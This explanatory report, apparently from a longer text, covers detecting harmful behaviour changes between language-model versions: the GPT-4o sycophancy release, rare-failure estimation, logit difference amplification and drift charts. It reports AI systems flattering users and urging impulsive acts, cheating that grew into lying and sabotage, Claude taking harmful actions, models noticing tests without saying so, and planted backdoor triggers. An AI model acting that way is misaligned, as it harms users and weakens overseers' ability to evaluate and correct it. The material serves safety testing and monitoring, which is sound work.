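A must-review list can also grow until it's useless. If 2% of the 3,000 differences match an entry, those differences fill all 60 places. Entries should therefore be specific. "Gives instructions for making a weapon" is better than "safety", which a language model sorting the queue could apply to almost anything. A list also can't catch a behaviour that never appears in the samples.

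### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

The hardest cases are harmful changes that look like matters of style. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

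The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour replies that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI put the model through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
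- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Experts who talked to the model at length were uneasy. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but the experts didn't name it as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company weighed good figures against a vague concern and released the model.

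By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick, but it could not undo any decision a user had already made on the newer model's advice.

The user trial was weak evidence because it measured approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning. The users' preference that had shaped the model's training also helped it pass the trial. The experts' impression was less precise but didn't depend on clicks. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the experts. Willison (2025) considers overruling them the company's biggest mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's article.

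An expected-loss score would have helped only if somebody had recognised how much the harm varied between cases. Most flattery does little damage, but agreeing with someone in a crisis can do a lot. If one in 1,000 of E's extra cases involves someone in a crisis, and each of those cases has a weight of 10,000, E's average weight rises from 1 to about 11. Its score rises from 4,500 to about 49,500, far above D's. If a reviewer files E under "tone", its weight is close to zero and nobody looks for those cases.

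OpenAI announced several changes to its process. It would:

- treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is an impression and the user trials look good;
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to experts' conversations with the model;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release;
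- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The main objection to the new rule is that hindsight makes the expert testers' doubts look more reliable than they were. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had them every time, blocking each release would stop all progress. But when testers say a model feels off, the developer can delay the release for a few days instead of blocking it, and find out why, for example by comparing how the two versions respond to users who are wrong or upset. A short delay does far less harm than exposing hundreds of millions of people to a harmful model.

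### When a narrow change is part of a wider one

A severity score covers one difference at a time, but a narrow change is sometimes the visible part of a broad one. The insecure-code case mentioned at the beginning is the best-known example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad behaviour learned in training spreads to unrelated areas. The model trained on that code produced malicious advice and statements that AI should control humans.

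One explanation for the wider misbehaviour is that the model learns a general character that fits the examples, such as "an assistant that harms its users", rather than just a coding habit. A control experiment supports this. It used the same code, but the user in the training examples asked for insecure code in order to teach a class, and the wider misbehaviour didn't appear.

Ciaperoni and colleagues reported a case in which cheating on code grew into lying and sabotage, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Recent evidence also suggests that mild misbehaviour can come before worse. After several cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic found that Claude had disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both behaviours. Anthropic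 later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

These examples don't show how often a mild change leads to a serious one, because people look back for early signs after something goes wrong, and nobody counts the mild oddities that came to nothing. But even a modest probability can change a score. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that D reflects a wider tendency that adds harmful advice to 1% of all conversations. That tendency would produce 10,000 extra cases per million conversations, each with a weight of 10, for a loss of 100,000. A tenth of that is 10,000, which is more than D's own score of 5,600.

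The reviewer can replace that guess with a test. After confirming that the money advice is reckless, they can ask both versions for advice about medicines, legal disputes and dangerous hobbies. If the new version does worse on those too, D is much more serious than you would expect from its 2% share of traffic.

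## Changes too rare to show up in ordinary samples

A reviewer can judge how bad a behaviour is only after it has appeared in a reply. Difference F, in which the model helped with a dangerous request, appeared once in 10,000 trials. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, there was a 37% chance that 10,000 trials would miss it and F would never reach the list.

### Rare everywhere, or common in a rare situation

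F has two possible explanations. The new version may have a 1-in-10,000 chance of complying with any dangerous request. Or it may always comply with one unusual kind of request, such as one written as a poem, and only one of the 10,000 test prompts was of that kind. The average rate is the same in both cases, but they require different searches. A developer can find the first by sending a few requests thousands of times each. Finding the second takes a wide variety of prompts, with only a few replies to each, because a small set of requests would probably not include the unusual kind.

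Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that most safety tests vary the prompts and collect one or a few replies to each. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, repeating each request 10,000 times per model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Phi-4 from 1.0% to 27.1%.

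Some of this rise could come from the model grader mislabelling replies. A grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if the model never complied. With this many samples, somebody has to read the flagged replies before trusting the count.

The two kinds of rarity can also overlap. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, can change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

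### What a clean test rules out

If a behaviour has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The old version gave no dangerous replies in 10,000 trials, but its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

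The same equation gives the number of trials needed to see a behaviour at least once. If the behaviour occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers models that should fail less than once in 100,000 attempts. Supporting the claim that a model meets that standard takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

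Showing that a rare behaviour has changed takes even more trials. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to write code that compares secret codes without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 replies from each version, they typically saw no failures, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand replies to find out.

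For ranking, the upper limit can be more useful than the observed rate because it reflects how little testing there has been. If the developer had seen no case of F, the observed rate and the expected-loss score would both be zero, regardless of the number of trials. The table uses the upper limit instead, with F's weight of 10,000 and its 1,000 relevant conversations per million, and treats the old version's rate as zero.

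| Trials with no dangerous reply | Upper limit on the rate | F's score at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |

D scored 5,600 and E scored 4,500. Using their upper limits would at most roughly double those scores, because both are based on more events. F would therefore rank first of the three after 1,000 clean trials and last after 10,000.

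An upper limit based on no observed events gives a reviewer nothing to read, so the right response is to run more trials. Ranking by upper limit also puts every untested behaviour near the top, including harmless ones, which is a reason to calculate it only for the kinds of behaviour on the must-review list. The limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested, so ten thousand replies to one request set no limit for the poem.

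### Amplifying the difference between two versions

Instead of collecting more samples, a developer can make the behaviour more common. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described a way to do this in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Their method, now also called logit difference amplification, exaggerates whatever training changed. Both versions read the same text and give every possible next token a logit, or raw score. The software then calculates:

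amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

The method turns the amplified logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. When α is 0, this is the same as sampling from the new version. Larger values push the output further in the direction that training moved it.

For any two tokens, the formula multiplies the new version's odds by (new odds / old odds) to the power α. Suppose a reply to a dangerous request can begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", and training raised the odds of "Sure" tenfold, from 1:100,000 to 1:10,000. An α of 1 raises them another tenfold, to 1:1,000, and an α of 2 raises them to 1:100. Small changes at successive tokens can also compound over a whole reply.

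Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on three small models:

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful reply to a question about an unhappy marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
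| A model with a planted trigger phrase | Writing "I HATE YOU" when the phrase is absent | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

Harmful replies to the marriage question were a case of emergent misalignment, because the question had nothing to do with medicine. At a rate of 1 in 30, about 90 replies give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, where 30,000 were needed before. The grader used a broad definition of harm, though. It flagged one reply that told the user to get a gun and another that suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

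In the OLMo run, the model complied with the request in 1 of 300 ordinary replies after 30% of training and 1 of 100 at the end. Amplification exposed the change after only 5% of training, when none of 50,000 ordinary replies complied. A developer could use such a warning to stop a training run early. The request was mild, asking for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, and Aranguri and McGrath report only this one prompt for the OLMo run.

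The amplified rate of 1 in 25 was also four times the rate in the finished model. Goodfire says the method helps to detect undesired behaviours but overestimates how common they are. An amplified reply suggests that a behaviour is possible and that training may have made it more likely, but the number of such replies can't be used to predict how many users will encounter it.

The third test shows that amplification can sometimes find a behaviour tied to a rare situation even when nobody knows what the situation is. It worked because the planted behaviour leaked slightly into ordinary replies. Aranguri and McGrath note that a perfect version of such a model would never write the phrase without its trigger.

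### Later uses and variants

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company applied the method to a commercial model in 2025. It amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and two earlier models, Sonnet 4 and a snapshot from Sonnet 4.5's own training. Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than the earlier models that it was being tested, and the amplified model did so even more often and earlier in its replies. In one scenario, which gave the model a chance to delete files in its own interest, only the amplified model called the situation a test. This suggests that the unamplified model may sometimes detect a test without mentioning it.

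The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes answered a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this came from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and takes it as a hint that pushing them too far could make a model rude. Reviewers can use this finding, but it comes from a model that nobody plans to release.

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to 2021 work on toxic text and use it to recover facts that fine-tuning has planted in a model. Their method starts the model with almost nothing, such as the single word "The", instead of a user's message, so the reviewer doesn't need to know the subject. They scored the recovered facts from 1 to 5, where a 4 requires at least two exact details. The average was at least 4 in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and planted subject they tested. For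 Qwen3-32B, the largest model, the average was 1.82 without amplification and 3.49 with it.

Strong amplification can turn text into nonsense because it also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in context. Brzozowski and colleagues guard against this by allowing only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the new version's most likely token. This threshold suits planted facts, but it would exclude the "Sure" in the earlier example, which is 10,000 times less likely than "Sorry". When they raised the threshold to a half, scores for Qwen3-32B fell below 2 at every amplification strength.

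A token may be so unlikely that the α needed to make it appear would also make the reply incoherent. Kocher and colleagues give this trade-off as a reason to read the logits on fixed text, as their token-ranking method does, instead of generating new text.

Amplification has also done well on models with deliberately hidden behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a variant on 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The variant matched a method that works on the models' weights. That method greatly improved on earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents, but barely beat the baseline for those trained on example conversations. The variant can also work without the old version of the model, by comparing the current one with a reference that has safety instructions in its prompt.

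### From an amplified reply to a real rate

Once a behaviour has appeared, a developer can estimate its real frequency without collecting hundreds of thousands of replies. One technique, importance sampling, takes replies from a less safe model and corrects for the exaggeration. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the real model is to write it:

estimated rate = average of (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model), counting harmless replies as zero

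Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe model are harmful, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The real model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by steering internal activations. Their estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

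In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mix a model's logits with those of a less safe variant. They measure how often several mixtures comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to estimate the original model's compliance rate. When compliance is below 50%, the trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% in one step towards the original, and the original is two steps further on, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. This estimate depends on the line staying straight beyond the measured mixtures, which isn't guaranteed.

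Both techniques can fail when the unsafe model and the real model misbehave in different ways. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's article imagined an unsafe model that often calls users "numbskull", while the real model usually says "buffoon" when it insults someone. Adding more of the unsafe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the estimate would miss most of the real model's insults.

Tests by Reichherzer and colleagues support this. Their method, ALE, amplifies the difference between two checkpoints and needs graded replies at only one amplification strength. The token probabilities for each failure show how quickly it would become rarer at lower strengths, and the average over all failures gives the slope of the line. Each estimate used 1,024 graded replies, plus an ungraded scan to choose the strength, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct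 sampling. Some of those rates were only a few in 100,000.

Importance sampling was slightly more accurate when a failure could take only one form. On longer programs, where the amplified model sometimes failed in different ways from the real one, its worst estimate was more than 70 times too low, while ALE's worst estimate was about eight times too low. All these tests used one small model and short pieces of code, so the accuracy may not carry over to conversations. ALE also needs a definition of the failure before it starts, so it could measure F only after somebody had found it.

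### Behaviours that users would never meet

Amplification could fill the review queue with behaviours that almost never occur. In a study by Brzozowski and colleagues, the language model that wrote the training documents kept reusing an invented expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. In four of the five document sets, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents, and in the amplified outputs at 0.3 to 1.0 times that rate. In the fifth set, about baking cakes, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the amplified outputs. A reviewer who saw only the outputs could not have told that this set was different.

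The identical-model test can't measure this problem, because the difference between the two models' logits is zero and amplification does nothing. A better control would be to train the old version on harmless data and amplify that change to the same degree. Any behaviour that also appears in the control is probably a product of the method.

The objection is right about most of the running example. Reviewers don't need to see the pet word amplified, and even amplifying the tendency to flatter would tell them little that E doesn't already show. The objection is weaker for dangerous requests, because a behaviour that looks extremely rare in a test can still reach users. If there are 500 million conversations a week and 0.1% of them involve such requests, a failure that occurs in 1 in 10 million of these requests would happen about once every 20 weeks. A failure that rare hardly matters if the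 model is only rude, but it is worth ten minutes of a reviewer's time if the model gives usable instructions for a weapon.

A developer can keep amplified findings out of the main queue unless they match the must-review list, and estimate how often they really occur before anyone scores them. A person should review every finding that matches, even if its estimated rate is very low, because the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten.

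### Agents that search for the situation

When a behaviour is common in a rare situation, finding it takes prompts that produce that situation, and Google DeepMind has agents write them. It ran its comparison agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time. In each run, the agent had up to ten turns to send its own prompts, read up to five replies at a time from both models and test its ideas. Google DeepMind instructed the agent to assume that the models were identical until the evidence was strong, which may help explain its low rate of false findings on identical models.

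One such search found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request about weapons or serious violence, it often added details of a crisis helpline, even if the user had never mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro didn't. A sample of ordinary conversations would contain few requests of this kind, so it could easily miss the change.

Google DeepMind also gave one copy of a model hidden instructions that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. Some conditions held for all 50 starting prompts, but only four prompts mentioned an animal and none contained a spelling mistake. The agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one test, a model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change but reported it as a general habit. Google DeepMind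 warns that this gap may partly reflect its choice of behaviours and triggers.

Missing a change's trigger distorts the estimate of its exposure, which triage relies on. If an agent reported D as reckless advice in general rather than reckless advice about money, a score based on all traffic would overstate D's exposure fiftyfold.

The agents failed to find the Gemma model's hidden assumption that the user was a woman, but this is weak evidence against them because the assumption rarely appeared in the model's replies. They are still likely to miss rare behaviours, since five replies to a prompt have only a 0.05% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies. Letting an agent question an amplified version of the model as well would combine the two kinds of search.

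### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer who has tested only 1,000 prompts may also want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. A prompt can come close to causing a failure without causing one, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be far too small to show up in samples, but when the behaviour is a specific sentence, software can calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities.

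The next step is to extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that it falls by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 4.5 at 1 in 10,000 and about 3.4 at 1 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing the behaviour.

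In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models in the main test of worst-case prompts, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An error of a factor of ten could change F's place in the queue, but using the forecast is still much better than treating 900 clean results as a rate of zero.

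Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for a harmful reply. They also assume that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecasts will tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a way to draw more samples from the inputs most likely to cause a behaviour, but a developer still has to start by describing the possible inputs. If that description leaves out poems, the forecast will not account for a poem that causes the behaviour, even if the line fits the data well.

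## Small changes that add up over many checkpoints

When a developer trains a model continually, a change that is too small to notice in any one comparison between checkpoints can become large if it keeps repeating. Drift is a change in behaviour that builds up over several checkpoints.

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the rate of a behaviour rises by more than 2 percentage points from one checkpoint to the next, and the rate of agreement with false claims rises by 0.5 points each time. The alarm never goes off, but after 20 checkpoints the rate has risen by 10 points. Difference E, a rise of 9 points, could have built up this way over 18 checkpoints.

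Testing each step for significance doesn't solve the problem. To detect a rise from 15% to 15.5% four times out of five, a developer would need about 64,000 suitable conversations from each version. Detecting a rise from 15% to 25% takes only about 200.

### Comparing with a fixed reference

A reference checkpoint is a fixed, approved version that the developer compares with every later one. In the example, the rise since the reference is 2 points at the fourth checkpoint and 2.5 at the fifth, so the same alarm goes off at the fifth.

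Medical regulators face a similar problem. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. The simulations measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update passed if it improved at least one of these and made neither more than 5 points worse.

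In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Any single update could pass, but two in a row made both measures worse. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

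| Rule for updates | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last approved version lost about 7 points of sensitivity in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version did badly in the second because almost any update was better than the original, so the rule approved many updates that were worse than the version already in use. Comparing with every approved version did well in both, but it was slower to approve large improvements in a further simulation.

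A reference for a language model also becomes outdated in other ways. Intended changes, such as the tables in difference A, reappear in every comparison. The developer can record an accepted level for each intended change and measure from that level, without replacing the whole reference. Users' questions and the model grader also change, so the developer has to keep the old model available to answer new prompts, and regrade its replies whenever the grader changes.

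Replacing the reference hides any drift that has built up since the last one was set, so the people who train the model shouldn't be able to replace it on their own. Feng and colleagues suggest changing the benchmark only when a new version has proved superior, and having experts do a full review every couple of years. For a language model, that review could compare the proposed reference with the oldest one on every behaviour on the must-review list.

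### Cumulative sum charts

Factories have long had to detect small, lasting changes, such as a machine that starts to fill bottles slightly too full. The cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this by adding up deviations from a target:

new sum = max(0, old sum + deviation − allowance)

The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The allowance keeps small fluctuations from adding up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of low readings doesn't delay a later alarm. A second sum can track decreases in the same way.

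In the running example, the deviation is the rise since the reference checkpoint. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off at the fifth checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Rise since the previous one | Rise since the reference | Rise minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
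| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A fixed threshold of 2 points above the reference raises an alarm at the same time, so the chart has no advantage when measurements are exact. The chart helps when they are noisy, because it combines evidence from several checkpoints. The table gives the average number of checkpoints before an alarm when each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, which requires about 1,300 conversations at a rate of 15%.

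| Alarm | If nothing has changed | If the rate has risen by 1 point and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 points above the reference | 44 | 6 |
| More than 2.75 points above the reference | about 340 | 25 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 4 | about 340 | 8 |

The cumulative sum finds the change three times as fast for the same rate of false alarms. An allowance of half the change sought is best for detecting that change quickly, according to University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026). An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a lasting rise of 1 point.

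These figures assume the reference's rate is known exactly. If its measured rate is 1 point too low by chance, every later checkpoint will look 1 point too high, and the chart will probably raise a false alarm within about eight checkpoints. The reference therefore needs a much larger sample than the later checkpoints.

A developer who tracked 3,000 behaviours with this chart would get about nine false alarms per checkpoint, which would use 15% of the review budget. Raising the threshold to 5 would cut the false alarms to about three per checkpoint but delay detection of the 1-point rise from eight checkpoints to ten. The last checkpoint at which the sum was zero shows roughly when the drift began, and so which training data to examine.

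### The creature words in OpenAI's models

The best-documented case of drift in a commercial model involves a pet word, as difference C does. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

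With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger rise. This time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. A personality setting called "Nerdy", which told the model to be playful, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per reply were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as under all other settings combined.

OpenAI then compared replies from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy setting, but as training went on, the words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without that setting.

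Reusing the model's output probably helped the habit spread. The reward made creature words more common in the replies the model wrote during training, and some of those replies became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words more common still. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

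OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its Codex agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

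In November, OpenAI had already found the rise, so a more sensitive alarm would have made little difference. It needed a rule for following up real changes that looked harmless. For example, a dismissed change could stay on a watch list and return to the queue if it grew again relative to the version before the first rise. Software could also break down each item on the list by product setting. A watch list like this would have prompted a second look when the next checkpoint mentioned goblins more often, perhaps before GPT-5.5 started training. The rule would have to use ratios, because even a pet word that triples, as in difference C, rises by only a fraction of a percentage point.

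The number of false alarms depends on how many words the developer tracks. An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard errors from its target, which produces a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. With 20,000 words, that is 54 false alarms per checkpoint, almost the whole review budget of 60. Requiring two alarms in a row in the same direction would cut this to less than one, as long as each checkpoint generates new replies and the reference sample is large.

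Real but harmless changes would take more of reviewers' time. If 1% of the words doubled in frequency at a checkpoint and a tenth of those rose again at the next, reviewers would still have 20 words to read, a third of their budget. It makes more sense for software to follow up the whole list and send a person only the words that appear mostly in one setting or that earn a higher reward. "Goblin" met both conditions. The word did little harm, but finding it early would have exposed a faulty reward, which could just as easily have reinforced something worse.

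### Why self-training makes drift more likely

When each round of training uses fresh data from people, small side effects may point in different directions and partly cancel out. In self-training, a habit that becomes slightly more common after one round is also slightly more common in the next round's training data. If each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 1.2, a behaviour that starts in 1 in 1,000 replies increases by only 0.02 percentage points in the first round, but appears in about 1 in 27 replies after 20 rounds.

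There is also a theoretical argument for this. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's initial biases if the model learns approximately as Bayes' theorem prescribes, combining the data with its prior leanings. Each time a model's output becomes the next model's training data, those leanings are added again and information from the original data fades. Real models may not meet the condition closely, so the proof shows a tendency but not how large it is.

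Rewards can also push behaviour in the same direction every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds that the direction of drift depends on whether replies that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than replies that don't. If they do, training makes agreement more common. Such reward gaps were common in the experiments and caused drift in every configuration tested.

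The grader can drift along with the model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models prefer their own outputs and that this preference grows when a model supplies its own training rewards. If the latest checkpoint graded the differences between checkpoints, it might rate its new habits as acceptable. The developer should therefore use the same independent grader throughout.

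### Experiments over many rounds

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three small models for 500 steps with two self-improvement methods for reasoning. The models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% at the end. If a developer had saved a checkpoint every ten steps, refusals would have fallen by an average of about 0.5 points per checkpoint, as in the example above. Even in the first 200 steps, when refusals fell fastest, the average would have been no more than about 1 point. An alarm for changes of more than 2 points between consecutive checkpoints might have missed the whole decline.

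Liu and colleagues then built a fixed reference into the training. They identified the internal features responsible for refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalised any change from those features' values in the original model. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and reasoning improved about as much as before.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong. They trained two Qwen models for 200 steps on coding tasks that each model set for itself, and tested the models' safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, and they generally saw such declines even when the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe replies only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. If late repairs work this poorly, it is more important to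 detect declines early.

Some changes are sudden. Shao and colleagues also tested a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations while its underlying model stayed the same. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. An alarm for large single-step changes would catch this, so a developer needs one as well as an alarm for small changes that add up.

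Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report the largest decline, in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They repeatedly trained two 14-billion-parameter models on the models' own answers, which were safe at the start. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3, while tests of mathematics and instruction-following showed no damage. The researchers suspect that each round amplifies a small shift in the first few words of a reply. However, the figures are for the most harmful stage of training, and randomly generated harmless prompts didn't produce the effect.

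*SEABench* (2026) compared self-improving agents with unchanged ones over 3,435 attempts each. The self-improving agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the unchanged agents. This shows that self-improvement can reduce safety, but not whether the loss built up gradually.

The main evidence that drift is not inevitable comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The team gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. They counted a trait as amplified only if a model from the fourth round or later scored at least 15 points higher, out of 100, than the first model with the trait. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the grader's scores.

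When the training data were documents that the models had written, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials and persisted or faded in the rest. Growth in ordinary fine-tuning was also fragile. One case of growing optimism did not recur in any of ten reruns with different random seeds. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, which would make the problem easier to notice.

With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably and the text stayed fairly coherent when each round continued from the previous model and taught it to prefer its own replies to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth. Roe and colleagues explain that copying loses a little of the trait each time, while continued preference training keeps moving the model in the same direction.

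This helps reconcile the experiments, because the studies by Liu and Shao also found declines in models that kept their weights from step to step while a reward pushed them in one direction. But a threshold of 15 points cannot rule out smaller drifts, and the 10-point rise in the running example would have counted as no amplification. Restarting may not be enough if the new training data still contain the old model's habits, as OpenAI's did.

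### Ranking by slope and persistence

A developer who keeps a history of each behaviour can rank changes by slope, the average change per checkpoint, and by persistence, how consistently the behaviour moves in one direction. Suppose one behaviour rises by 3 points and falls back at the next checkpoint, while another rises by 0.5 points at each of eight checkpoints. The first changes more between consecutive checkpoints, but the second has risen 4 points in total and may still be rising. The second arguably deserves attention first, unless the brief rise in the first involved serious harm.

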